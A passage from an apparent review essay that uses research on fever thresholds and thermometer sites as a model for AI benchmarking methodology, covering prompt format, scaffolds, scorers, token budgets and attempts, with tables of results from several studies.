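Data from emergency departments, where doctors usually apply one limit all day, show that some correction is needed. *Fever Incidence Is Much Lower in the Morning than the Evening* (Harding, Pompei and colleagues, 2020) analysed 93,225 temperatures from a Boston hospital. Between 7 and 9 a.m., 1.6% of readings were 38.0 °C or higher, compared with 4.1% between 7 and 9 p.m., a rate 2.5 times as high. In a national survey covering 202,181 adult visits, the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. Adjusting for 12 patient and visit characteristics, including age and arrival by ambulance, barely changed the ratio.

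Harding and colleagues suspect that a fixed limit misses fevers in the morning and produces false ones in the evening, but they could not tell how much each error contributes or rule out that different kinds of patients come in at different hours. Exergen, a thermometer manufacturer, paid for the research, supplied the Boston thermometers and took part in the analysis. The national data partly guard against bias because they came from a government survey and had the same pattern.

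The team then tried the limits of 37.2 and 37.7 °C on both sets of data. The limits should have evened out the numbers of morning and evening fevers, but they overcorrected, and fevers became much more common in the morning than in the evening. They also raised the share of Boston patients with a fever from 2.9% to 7.4%.

Harding and colleagues suggest that the original study was too small and included nobody with a fever. Only about seven of 700 readings lie above the 99th percentile, and fewer at any one hour, so neither limit was precise.

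The daily rhythm also doesn't shift all temperatures by the same amount. In the Boston data, high temperatures rose and fell more over the day than average ones did, so a correction that fits healthy people in the morning may be the wrong size for people with fevers. AI testers who suspect that a model's scores vary with the hour would have to check whether strong and weak results vary by the same amount before correcting for it.

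### Differences between people

Healthy people's temperatures differ even when measured at one body site, with one type of device and at a fixed hour. In *One size does not fit all*, Diamond, Lye and colleagues (2021) asked 96 adults in the Vancouver area to take their own oral temperature 14 times over two weeks with the same model of thermometer. The participants' average temperatures ranged from 35.2 to 37.4 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.42 °C. Each person's readings varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.32 °C.

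Someone whose usual temperature is 35.2 °C could warm by two degrees and still be inside the normal oral range, while someone who usually averages 37.4 °C would be at the top of that range when well. No population range can be right for both of them, however carefully researchers match it to the thermometer.

Diamond and colleagues found no difference between morning and evening readings. This doesn't contradict the daily rhythm, because participants took their temperatures at about 7:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. and so missed both the early-morning low and the late-afternoon peak. Many were probably lying in bed, which lowers body temperature.

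The researchers want doctors to record each patient's own normal temperature, and they think one reading at a yearly check-up would be enough. Judging by their figures, one reading would help only a little. Healthy patients' readings vary around the population average with a standard deviation of about 0.53 °C (√(0.42² + 0.32²)). Comparing each new reading with one earlier reading from the same patient reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 °C (√2 × 0.32), and comparing it with the average of 14 earlier readings reduces it to about 0.33 °C.

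The reference change value is the smallest difference between two results from one subject that exceeds expected variation. Here it is 1.96 × 0.45, or about 0.9 °C. If a patient measured 36.0 °C at last year's check-up, the doctor could not treat a rise as more than ordinary variation until the reading reached 36.9 °C. Judging an AI model by departures from its own baseline, as Jeong proposes, would likewise require repeated runs to estimate how much the model's scores ordinarily vary.

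Researchers have started to test personal fever limits on patients with neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that makes infections especially dangerous. According to the pilot study *Personalized Cutoffs for the Diagnosis of Neutropenic Fever*, by the same team as the review of 36 studies, the standard limit for these patients is a single oral reading of 38.3 °C, or 38.0 °C sustained over an hour. Requiring the lower temperature to last an hour guards against random error, but both limits are the same for a patient who normally measures 35.5 °C and one who normally measures 37 °C.

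### One limit for every thermometer

Vaccine researchers had to deal with all of these differences to compare rates of fever after vaccination. The Brighton Collaboration, which writes standard definitions of harmful events after vaccination, set up a working group to define fever. The group published its definition in *Fever as an adverse event following immunization* (Marcy, Kohl and colleagues, 2004) after a review of more than 400 articles.

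The group accepted that each body site has its own normal range. It also concluded that there are "no reliable mathematical formulae" for predicting one site's temperature from another's, and that no site in ordinary clinical use is consistently better than the rest. Yet it defined fever as a single reading of 38.0 °C or higher, regardless of device, site, the person's age or surroundings.

Marcy and colleagues concede that the number is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it as a conservative reading of the definitions that doctors, researchers and the public already used. A simple rule also suited their purpose, which was to make data from vaccine studies in rich and poor countries comparable. They state that the guidelines are not criteria for managing sick children.

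The lack of a conversion formula explains why the group didn't translate 38.0 °C into an equivalent for each site. The group could still have set a separate limit for each site, based on healthy people's readings there. Marcy and colleagues do not discuss this option, and in 2004 they had no review as large as the one by Geneva and colleagues to draw on.

A single fever limit is much harder to reach with some methods than with others. In Geneva and colleagues' ranges, 38.0 °C is 0.24 °C above the top of the normal range for rectal readings and 1.07 °C above the top for armpit readings. In the Sierra Leone data, about 16% of rectal readings and about 7% of armpit readings were fevers at that limit. If two vaccine trials differed only in which of these readings they took, the vaccine in the rectal trial would seem to cause more than twice as many fevers as the other.

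The Brighton guidelines partly guard against this mistake with rules on reporting. Researchers must record the route and device for every temperature, use only validated devices, and, where possible, keep the method the same within and between study groups. Ideally, they should compare vaccinated people with a control group. If both groups use armpit thermometers, the trial will miss many fevers in both, so the comparison stays fair. Researchers should also report results in steps of 0.5 °C so that readers can apply a different limit later.

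Brighton therefore requires researchers to report the method but does not give each method its own limit. Developers of AI benchmarks could do the same by fixing one pass mark, publishing the full configuration and breaking down the scores so that others can apply their own cut-off. Readers would still have to avoid comparing pass rates across configurations, because a common pass mark would not make the configurations equivalent.

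### Disagreement over the threshold

Hospitals have not settled on one limit either. Niven, Laupland and colleagues (2013) surveyed 139 intensive care units in 23 countries for *Diagnosis and management of temperature abnormality in ICUs*. The 117 units that used a specific threshold for fever gave 14 different values, from 37.0 to 40.0 °C. The median was 38.2 °C, and half of the thresholds were between 38.0 and 38.5 °C. One person answered for each unit, and Niven and colleagues caution that the report of 40.0 °C may be an error.

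Different thresholds would make sense if each unit had matched its threshold to its thermometer. The main measurement site was the armpit in 58 units, the ear in 30, the bladder in 16 and the rectum in 12. But the published results do not pair thresholds with sites, so we can't tell whether units that relied on the armpit set lower thresholds. Only 65% of the units had a protocol for using thermometers.

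American guidelines for intensive care recommended a fever threshold of 38.3 °C. Kushimoto and colleagues note that the guidelines also advised against armpit readings because these run well below the true temperature. The survey suggests that many units followed neither recommendation. Niven and colleagues found no significant link between a unit's threshold and either its death rate or the time it took to give patients adequate treatment, but the comparison was exploratory, and a survey of stated practice could easily miss a modest effect.

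Specialists in childhood fever also failed to reach agreement in a recent study. *Defining fever-related discomfort in children* (Milani, Purssell and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Seven experts from seven high-income countries voted on statements about when a feverish child needs treatment for discomfort. Consensus required 75% agreement, or six of the seven votes.

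The definition of fever was the only statement that never reached consensus. The first version used the WHO definition, an armpit temperature above 37.5 °C, and none of the seven experts accepted it. The organisers replaced it with a much weaker statement, that the definition depends on national guidelines or local protocols. Five of the seven agreed in both the second and third rounds, one vote short of consensus. The panel was so small that one person's opinion decided the outcome, but the group still could not formally agree even that definitions vary.

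The WHO limit is the clearest example of a fever threshold adjusted to the method. In Sierra Leone, using it instead of 38.0 °C identified 31 more fevers but produced about 14 more false alarms. The experts may have refused to adopt it for other reasons, since the statement also applied 37.5 °C to the ear and excluded rectal and oral readings. National guidelines also differ. According to Milani and colleagues, American paediatric guidelines recommend rectal measurement for infants and set the limit at 38.0 °C. The British guidelines discourage rectal measurement in children under five, and give temperatures at which serious illness becomes more likely instead of a definition of fever.

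The German guideline for children treated outside hospital limits which measurement methods to use. Niehues, Krafft and colleagues (2026), in *The Outpatient Management of Fever in Children and Adolescents*, recommend a digital rectal thermometer for babies under three months and accept an infrared ear thermometer from the age of one year. They reject armpit readings at every age because even trained users find only 42% of fevers that way. Since the guideline excludes armpit readings, it doesn't need a separate normal range for them.

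The guideline keeps the customary German fever threshold of 38.5 °C, although English-language guidelines mostly use 38.0 °C. Niehues and colleagues give no medical reason for the difference. They also cite a meta-analysis in which 37.8 °C was the best cut-off for ear thermometers, detecting 92% of fevers with 91% specificity, but they do not define fever separately for ear readings.

The temperature limit is lower for babies under three months because serious bacterial infection is a particular danger at that age. A baby this young with a rectal temperature of 38.0 °C or more needs a careful examination by a doctor. This is a decision limit based on risk, and it differs from the general definition of fever. About 30% of infants with invasive bacterial infections never reached 38.5 °C. For older children, Niehues and colleagues found that the height of a fever has little value in predicting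 serious illness, so they advise doctors and parents to base treatment on how unwell the child seems.

Thermometer studies support using separate normal ranges to describe healthy people, at least for sites as different as the armpit and the rectum. Clinical practice does not follow those ranges consistently. The WHO study group lowered the fever threshold for the armpit, the Brighton group kept one threshold for every site, and the German guideline dropped armpit measurement. Each choice is defensible because a fever threshold is a decision limit, and its best value depends on the harm from a missed infection or a false alarm as well as on what is normal. Fever is therefore a good precedent for giving each AI evaluation method its own reference interval, but a weaker one for giving each method its own pass mark.

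## Controlled experiments on prompt format and scaffolding

To tell an offset from an interaction, a tester has to run the same models on the same questions with each method, as the paired thermometer studies did with patients. Gringras did this for safety scores on a large scale. The main experiment used six models in the versions available in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each was to answer 2,617 questions on bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy in four configurations:

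- Direct access: the model receives the question and answers it in one call.
- ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question.
- Multi-agent: a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines the replies into a final answer.

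Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysis, recording them publicly before collecting data to prevent anyone from choosing an analysis to suit the results. The study produced 62,808 runs, of which 60,112 were usable. Most of the discarded runs were sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro that the provider had sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models. Because such errors can happen, testers need to check which model version answered.

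### Multiple choice and free text

The format comparison was a smaller experiment, with 220 questions and the same models except Gemini. Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data but did not preregister it. Each model answered every question twice in each format, once directly and once through a simple scaffold that included the whole question in every call. The scaffold made almost no difference to the totals, so the table combines the direct and scaffolded results.

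| Questions | Number | Multiple choice | Free text | Average gap (points) | Gaps for single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +2.9 to +32.9 |
| Truthfulness | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | – |
| Bias | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | +3.3 to +9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −7.0 to −11.0 |

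Models probably scored higher on the multiple-choice version of MMLU partly because they can recognise an answer they could not have recalled. On the sycophancy questions, the options show the model the flattering answer, while in free text the model has to write its own. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Part of the MMLU gap came from poor conversion to free text, because three of the 50 questions still referred to the removed options. Without those three, the gap under direct access fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

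For bias, models hedging in free text on ambiguous questions explains little of the gap. The gap was 8.2 points on questions where the passage gave the answer, which was larger than on the many ambiguous questions, where the correct response is that the passage doesn't give the answer.

The MMLU gap is close to a constant offset across models. All five did better with answer options, and their gaps differ by at most four answers out of 100. The sycophancy gap is an interaction between method and model, as the earlier comparison of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 showed.

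The free-text bias scores all lie between 97.5% and 100%, a range of three answers out of 120. A reference interval for them would be so narrow that one or two odd answers could make a model look abnormal.

### Why map-reduce lowers measured safety

In the main experiment, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time with direct access and 68.6% with map-reduce. The difference is 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

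Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained answer options, but these appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, three of the 148 to the second and five of the 125 to the third. The last call saw the options and had to choose one based on replies that the workers had almost always written without them.

To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras put them back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. Missing options therefore explain much of the fall for some models, but not all of it. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when models reasoned step by step with the options in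 view.

A tester can't estimate one correction for format and another for the scaffold and then add them, because the effect of format could not have predicted the effect of map-reduce. Removing the answer options raised bias scores when the free-text reply was the final answer, but bias scores fell by 8.3 points when map-reduce removed the options partway through. On the ambiguous questions, DeepSeek chose the biased answer 28.9% of the time under map-reduce, compared with 2.7% under direct access.

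As with the forehead thermometers, a scaffold's name doesn't fully define the method. Gringras tried a map-reduce version from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI agents, that also shows the original question to the workers. On the same 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with the LangChain version and 28 with the main experiment's version. A reference interval for "map-reduce" would have to cover both.

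### Effects that cancel out in the average

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall score by only 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points was too small to affect a decision about releasing a model. Both scaffolds met the study's criterion for equivalence, because the whole 90% confidence interval for each difference lay within 2 points of zero. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than a non-significant difference, which may only mean that the sample was too small.

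On individual benchmarks, only four of the 12 comparisons passed the same test. The table shows the change from direct access in percentage points, and an asterisk marks each result that counted as equivalent.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusal | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

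The multi-agent scaffold looked harmless overall because gains on truthfulness and sycophancy offset a loss on bias. The critic's prompt listed bias among the faults to look for, which may have made the models too cautious. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage gave the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous ones.

In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only their instructions. Forceful instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. Forceful instructions to check for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores, by 0.4 points for Opus 4.6 and 18.7 for Llama 4. With mild instructions, the same chain of calls changed bias scores by less than 4 points. A description such as "multi-agent scaffold with four calls" would omit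 the wording of the instructions, which mattered most.

The gain on refusal under map-reduce is also not entirely reassuring. The benchmark has 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse, so a model can score higher by refusing fewer requests of both kinds. GPT-5.2 improved by refusing 37.1% of the harmless requests, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful ones, 83.2%, down from 94.4%.

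### Opposite effects on the same questions

The clearest interaction in the main experiment appeared in the 500 sycophancy questions, where map-reduce hardly changed the average score. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user.

| Model | Direct access | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
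| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic model with direct access, 38 points ahead of Llama 4, but ranked third with map-reduce, 2.4 points ahead of Llama 4. A tester who saw an average effect near zero and used the direct-access scores without correction would have overestimated Opus 4.6's map-reduce score by 17 points and underestimated Llama 4's by 19.

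Gringras suggests a possible reason. Each question introduces a user with certain views, and the step that splits up the question sometimes copies those views into the sub-questions. The final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time when this happened and 60.3% when it didn't. Opus 4.6 copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions on about half the items, and Llama 4 on about a quarter. But DeepSeek copied them even more often than Opus 4.6 and lost only 4.2 points. Llama 4 also started so low that it had far more room to rise than to fall. The analysis was exploratory, so copying may be only part of the explanation.

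### Generalizability theory

If the ranking of models changes from one benchmark or scaffold to the next, an overall score depends on which benchmarks or scaffolds the tester chose. Testers can measure how much this choice affects the score with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book.

Suppose that several pupils sit several exam papers, each marked by several examiners. If the same pupils do best on every paper with every examiner, their average marks would probably hold up on a new set of papers. If the order changes with each paper, the averages say more about the choice of papers. The theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each source and combines the results in a coefficient:

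G = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + error variance from interactions)

The error term shrinks as the tester averages over more papers or examiners, because their peculiarities partly cancel out. G ranges from 0, where the averages reveal nothing lasting about the subjects, to 1, where the subjects would keep the same relative positions under new conditions.

Gringras treated models as pupils, benchmarks as exam papers and scaffolds as examiners. The five models with complete data had a generalizability coefficient (G) of 0.251, so about a quarter of the variation in their average safety scores would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimated standard deviation between models is about 2.6 percentage points. This G implies that interactions between models, benchmarks and scaffolds add an error of about 4.5 points to each model's average.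 Two models whose averages differ by 5 points could easily swap places under a new set of benchmarks and scaffolds.

The estimate of G is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good), mainly because it is based on only five models. Other ways of handling the data gave 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58. Gringras estimates that even eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G only to 0.51.

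The largest part of the variation came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another, and scaffolds contributed less. This is hardly surprising, since the score averages bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, which are different properties. The low value of G is a reason not to set a reference interval for "overall safety", but it doesn't rule out an interval for one benchmark in one configuration.

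### Weaknesses of the experiment

The format experiment also changed the scorer, because only the free-text answers went to a language-model judge. Gringras had a language model review 30 of the free-text bias answers and it found no lenient marking, but no human re-marked them. Some of the average gap may therefore come from the judge. The differing gaps on sycophancy are harder to explain this way, because a judge that was lenient to every model would have raised all their scores. To produce such different gaps, the judge would have had to strongly favour Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2.

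Gringras, the paper's only author, built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the software might suit that model in ways that are hard to notice. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Leaving Opus 4.6 out reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still clearly more than chance, but the small losses under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. Even if the software favored Opus 4.6, that model had the largest overall loss of the six under map-reduce, at 15.5 points. Still, a team that builds its software with a different model should repeat the experiment.

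### Prompts and leaderboard positions

Researchers had known for some time that prompts affect scores on capability tests. Mizrahi and colleagues showed in 2024 that rewording the instructions could change both scores and rankings. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this matters on HELM, an established framework for comparing models. They ran six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine with five prompting methods:

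- HELM's standard prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning
- the same instruction in a more structured layout
- that layout with a request to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting
- two automatic methods that search for the best worked examples to include, one of which also rewrites the instruction

The table shows average scores across the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Best of the five | Gain with the best (points) |
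|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The best prompt raised scores by an average of 6 points. Picking the best of several results exaggerates the gain, but only slightly here, because chain of thought alone raised scores by 5.7 points. The automatic searches added almost nothing beyond that. o3 Mini, the only one of the six models built to reason before it answers, gained the least.

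The best prompts changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks, but some of these changes are too small to trust. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best prompts, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The evidence is much stronger on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where o3 Mini led by 13 points with the standard prompt and the best prompts brought the two models nearly level. When scores are averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models rank in the same order in every column of the table.

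Newer models have superseded all six. Leading models now usually reason before answering, so o3 Mini is probably the best guide to how much they would gain from being asked to reason. That would make this prompt effect smaller today. Other changes to the instructions still strongly affected the newer models that Gringras tested.

### Evidence that prompts matter less

The best evidence for an offset comes from Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and tested 34 models on the paraphrases. Most models scored lower than they had on the original wording. On MMLU, 28 scored lower, five about the same and one higher.

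Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the models' ranking. Lunardi and colleagues found a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. If paraphrasing lowers nearly every score but hardly changes the ranking, a tester could give paraphrased questions their own interval and lose little.

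However, the models' average scores in this study ranged from 24%, which is no better than guessing, to 87%. With scores this spread out, only a very erratic method would change the ranking much. Developers usually want to compare models that are only a few points apart, and a tau of 0.9 still allows some of those pairs to swap places. Rankings can also stay the same when a change in method shifts some models' scores more than others.

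*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares the effects of prompts and models. Several models graded the quality of 2,780 journal articles using 58 similar prompts, and the study measured how well their grades correlated with one human expert's. The choice of model usually affected this correlation more than the choice of prompt did. ChatGPT 4.1-mini's correlation was 0.32 with its worst prompt, higher than DeepSeek R1's 0.26 with its best.

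In the same data, the effect of a prompt depended strongly on the model. The prompts that worked best for Google's Gemma3 tended to work worst for ChatGPT 4.1-mini, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two models' results across the 58 prompts. Llama 4 Scout's results ranged from 0.03 to 0.40, so its rank among the models depended on the prompt. Prompts can therefore have small effects on average but large effects on a particular model.

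For each of the five models tested this way, the average of the grades from all 58 prompts matched the expert's grades better than any single prompt did. For differences in wording that are not of interest, averaging over many prompts may be more useful than a separate interval for each one. However, the study's task is unusual, and one person supplied all the expert grades.

### The effect of the scorer

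Some apparent effects of prompts and scaffolds come from the way a program marks the answers. In one of Gringras's side experiments, two commercial-style agent frameworks differed by 48 points on factual questions about AI. The marking program looked for a single capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" in longer replies as a choice of option I. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points.

Marking rules can also affect one model much more than others. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. Gringras's program took the last option in each reply as the answer. This rule raised Llama 4's score on the bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. Testers who took the first option would have mistaken a fault in their own software for a serious weakness in Llama 4.

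Crude scoring can reverse a result. An early version of Gringras's analysis detected refusals by searching for keywords. Using a language model as judge instead changed four of five exploratory findings, and a fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6. Critics of research on prompt sensitivity therefore have good reason to ask how the researchers scored the answers.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini mark one set of its own answers on 13 numerical scales. The answers, criteria and judge stayed the same, and the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. Some of the changes from a 0–5 scale were:

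| Judge's scale | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Chat quality (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −4.1 |
| 0 to 100 | +1.3 | +0.5 | −4.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −1.3 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| −5 to 2 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +0.6 |

Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 are all ordinary choices, though few testers would ask for marks between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving from 0–5 to 0–100 raised the mathematics score and lowered the chat score, so a single correction for scale would not work on every benchmark. Individual marks were less stable than the averages. Across all the scales, 14.2% of marks differed by more than 10 points from the mark on the 0–5 scale. These differences were more common where the judge had to assess quality than where it could check an answer.

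Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs of the judge. The scale from 0.74 to 1.48 produced disagreements of more than 10 points on 28.8% of the chat answers in one experiment and 13.8% in another. Kim and colleagues also tested 17 judges and found that stronger and larger ones were generally less sensitive to the scale. The main comparison used answers from only one model, so it can't show whether a change of scale shifts every model's score by the same amount. The table matching clinical terms to AI terms treated the scorer as a thermometer, on the assumption that two scorers differ by a steady amount, but the difference varies at least across benchmarks.

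### Which differences are offsets

We can apply the laboratory rule for a change of method, with its r² threshold of 0.7, to the AI experiments with a published score for each model. The results are rough because there are only five or six models instead of the recommended 40. The average changes are simple averages over models, so they can differ slightly from the figures above.

| Change of method | Source | Models | Average change (points) | r² |
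|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to ReAct, all safety questions | Gringras | 6 | −0.8 | 0.96 |
| Standard prompt to chain of thought, seven benchmarks | Aali and colleagues | 6 | +5.7 | 0.98 |
| Standard prompt to chain of thought, medical calculations | Aali and colleagues | 6 | +10.0 | 0.75 |
| Standard prompt to chain of thought, school mathematics | Aali and colleagues | 6 | +4.7 | 0.19 |
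| Multiple choice to free text, sycophancy | Gringras | 5 | +19.6 | 0.51 |
| Direct access to map-reduce, sycophancy | Gringras | 5 | +0.5 | 0.20 |

ReAct and direct access could share an interval for the combined score but not for refusal, where they differ by 5 points. The gap between the two formats on MMLU also behaves like an offset, as does the effect of paraphrasing a question, though less closely. A tester could handle these differences with either a correction or a separate interval.

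Chain of thought is an intermediate case. It helped weak models more than strong ones, so adding the same number of points to every score would be wrong. But multiplying a model's old average by 0.6 and adding 30 gives its new average to within one point, so a laboratory would convert such scores and would not need a new interval.

That regularity disappears on single benchmarks. In school mathematics, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 9.6 points and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.9. The medical calculations have an r² of 0.75, which passes the laboratory's threshold of 0.7. Yet the line predicts 36.1% for o3 Mini and 29.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while their actual scores were 34.2% and 35.3%. The threshold is too lenient for deciding which of two models is better, because the line can pass it and still rank them in the wrong order.

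The two sycophancy comparisons are interactions, and both fail the test. Under the Harris–Boyd rule, map-reduce also needs separate intervals because the standard deviation among models falls from 14.4 points under direct access to 6.6 under map-reduce, even though the averages are almost the same. Separate intervals would stop a tester from judging a map-reduce score against the direct-access spread. But a developer who has only a direct-access score would still have to test the model in the product's own configuration to learn how sycophantic it will be inside a map-reduce product.

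## Comparisons of one model tested with more or less effort

Changing the format of a question can move a score in either direction, but letting a model work harder usually raises it. Evaluators who want to elicit more capability can change:

- Reasoning effort: a setting, with labels such as "high" or "maximum", for how much the model reasons before answering.
- Token budget: how much text the model may read and write during a task. A token is a word or part of a word.
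- Attempts: how many answers the model may submit, and whether it learns which were right.
- Tools: for example, web search or the ability to run code.
- Scaffold: whether it makes the model plan first or check its own work, for instance.

### Token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities, measured how larger token budgets affect scores. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, ten times per task, with the same scaffold and high reasoning effort throughout. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it reached its best score, so they could also work out from one long run what the model would have scored on any smaller budget.

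| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
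| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A budget 625 times larger made almost no difference on HealthBench. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are also small, but that is because testers already allow large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the starting budget is 1 million tokens.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath also varied widely. McFadyen and colleagues give a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average, which is almost as large as the average. Adding 12 points to every model's low-budget score would therefore be wrong for many models. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

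Newer models tend to gain more from a large token budget. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, the best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, a horizon that seemed to double every eight months at the small budget would double every five months at the large one.

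According to AISI, the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models lose little because they could not do those tasks anyway. A reference interval set at a small budget would therefore hide some of the difference between old and new models.

In an earlier study of hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 17 points, and adding another 17 would take a budget of a billion tokens. A relationship this steady would be easy to turn into a curve of expected scores.

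### Attempts and feedback

A model that succeeds only some of the time looks more capable when it gets more attempts. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed it three times. If its true success rate is 30%, its chance of succeeding at least once is 66% in three attempts (1 − 0.7^3) and 97% in ten, and one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

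McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers within a single run. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it.

A run without feedback counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Counting any right answer makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less sense for medical advice, because a patient can't pick the correct answer out of five.

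### Scaffolds and tools

The research group Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up tests of models working as agents. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Prompts mattered much less on a simpler test of 198 science questions. An open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and amounts of randomness, and its score varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything.

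*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and reading files. One was a version of ReAct, the step-by-step scaffold that Gringras also tested. The other two made the model plan first, and one of these also had it rate its own progress. On the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, Opus, the strongest, gained the most from planning on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

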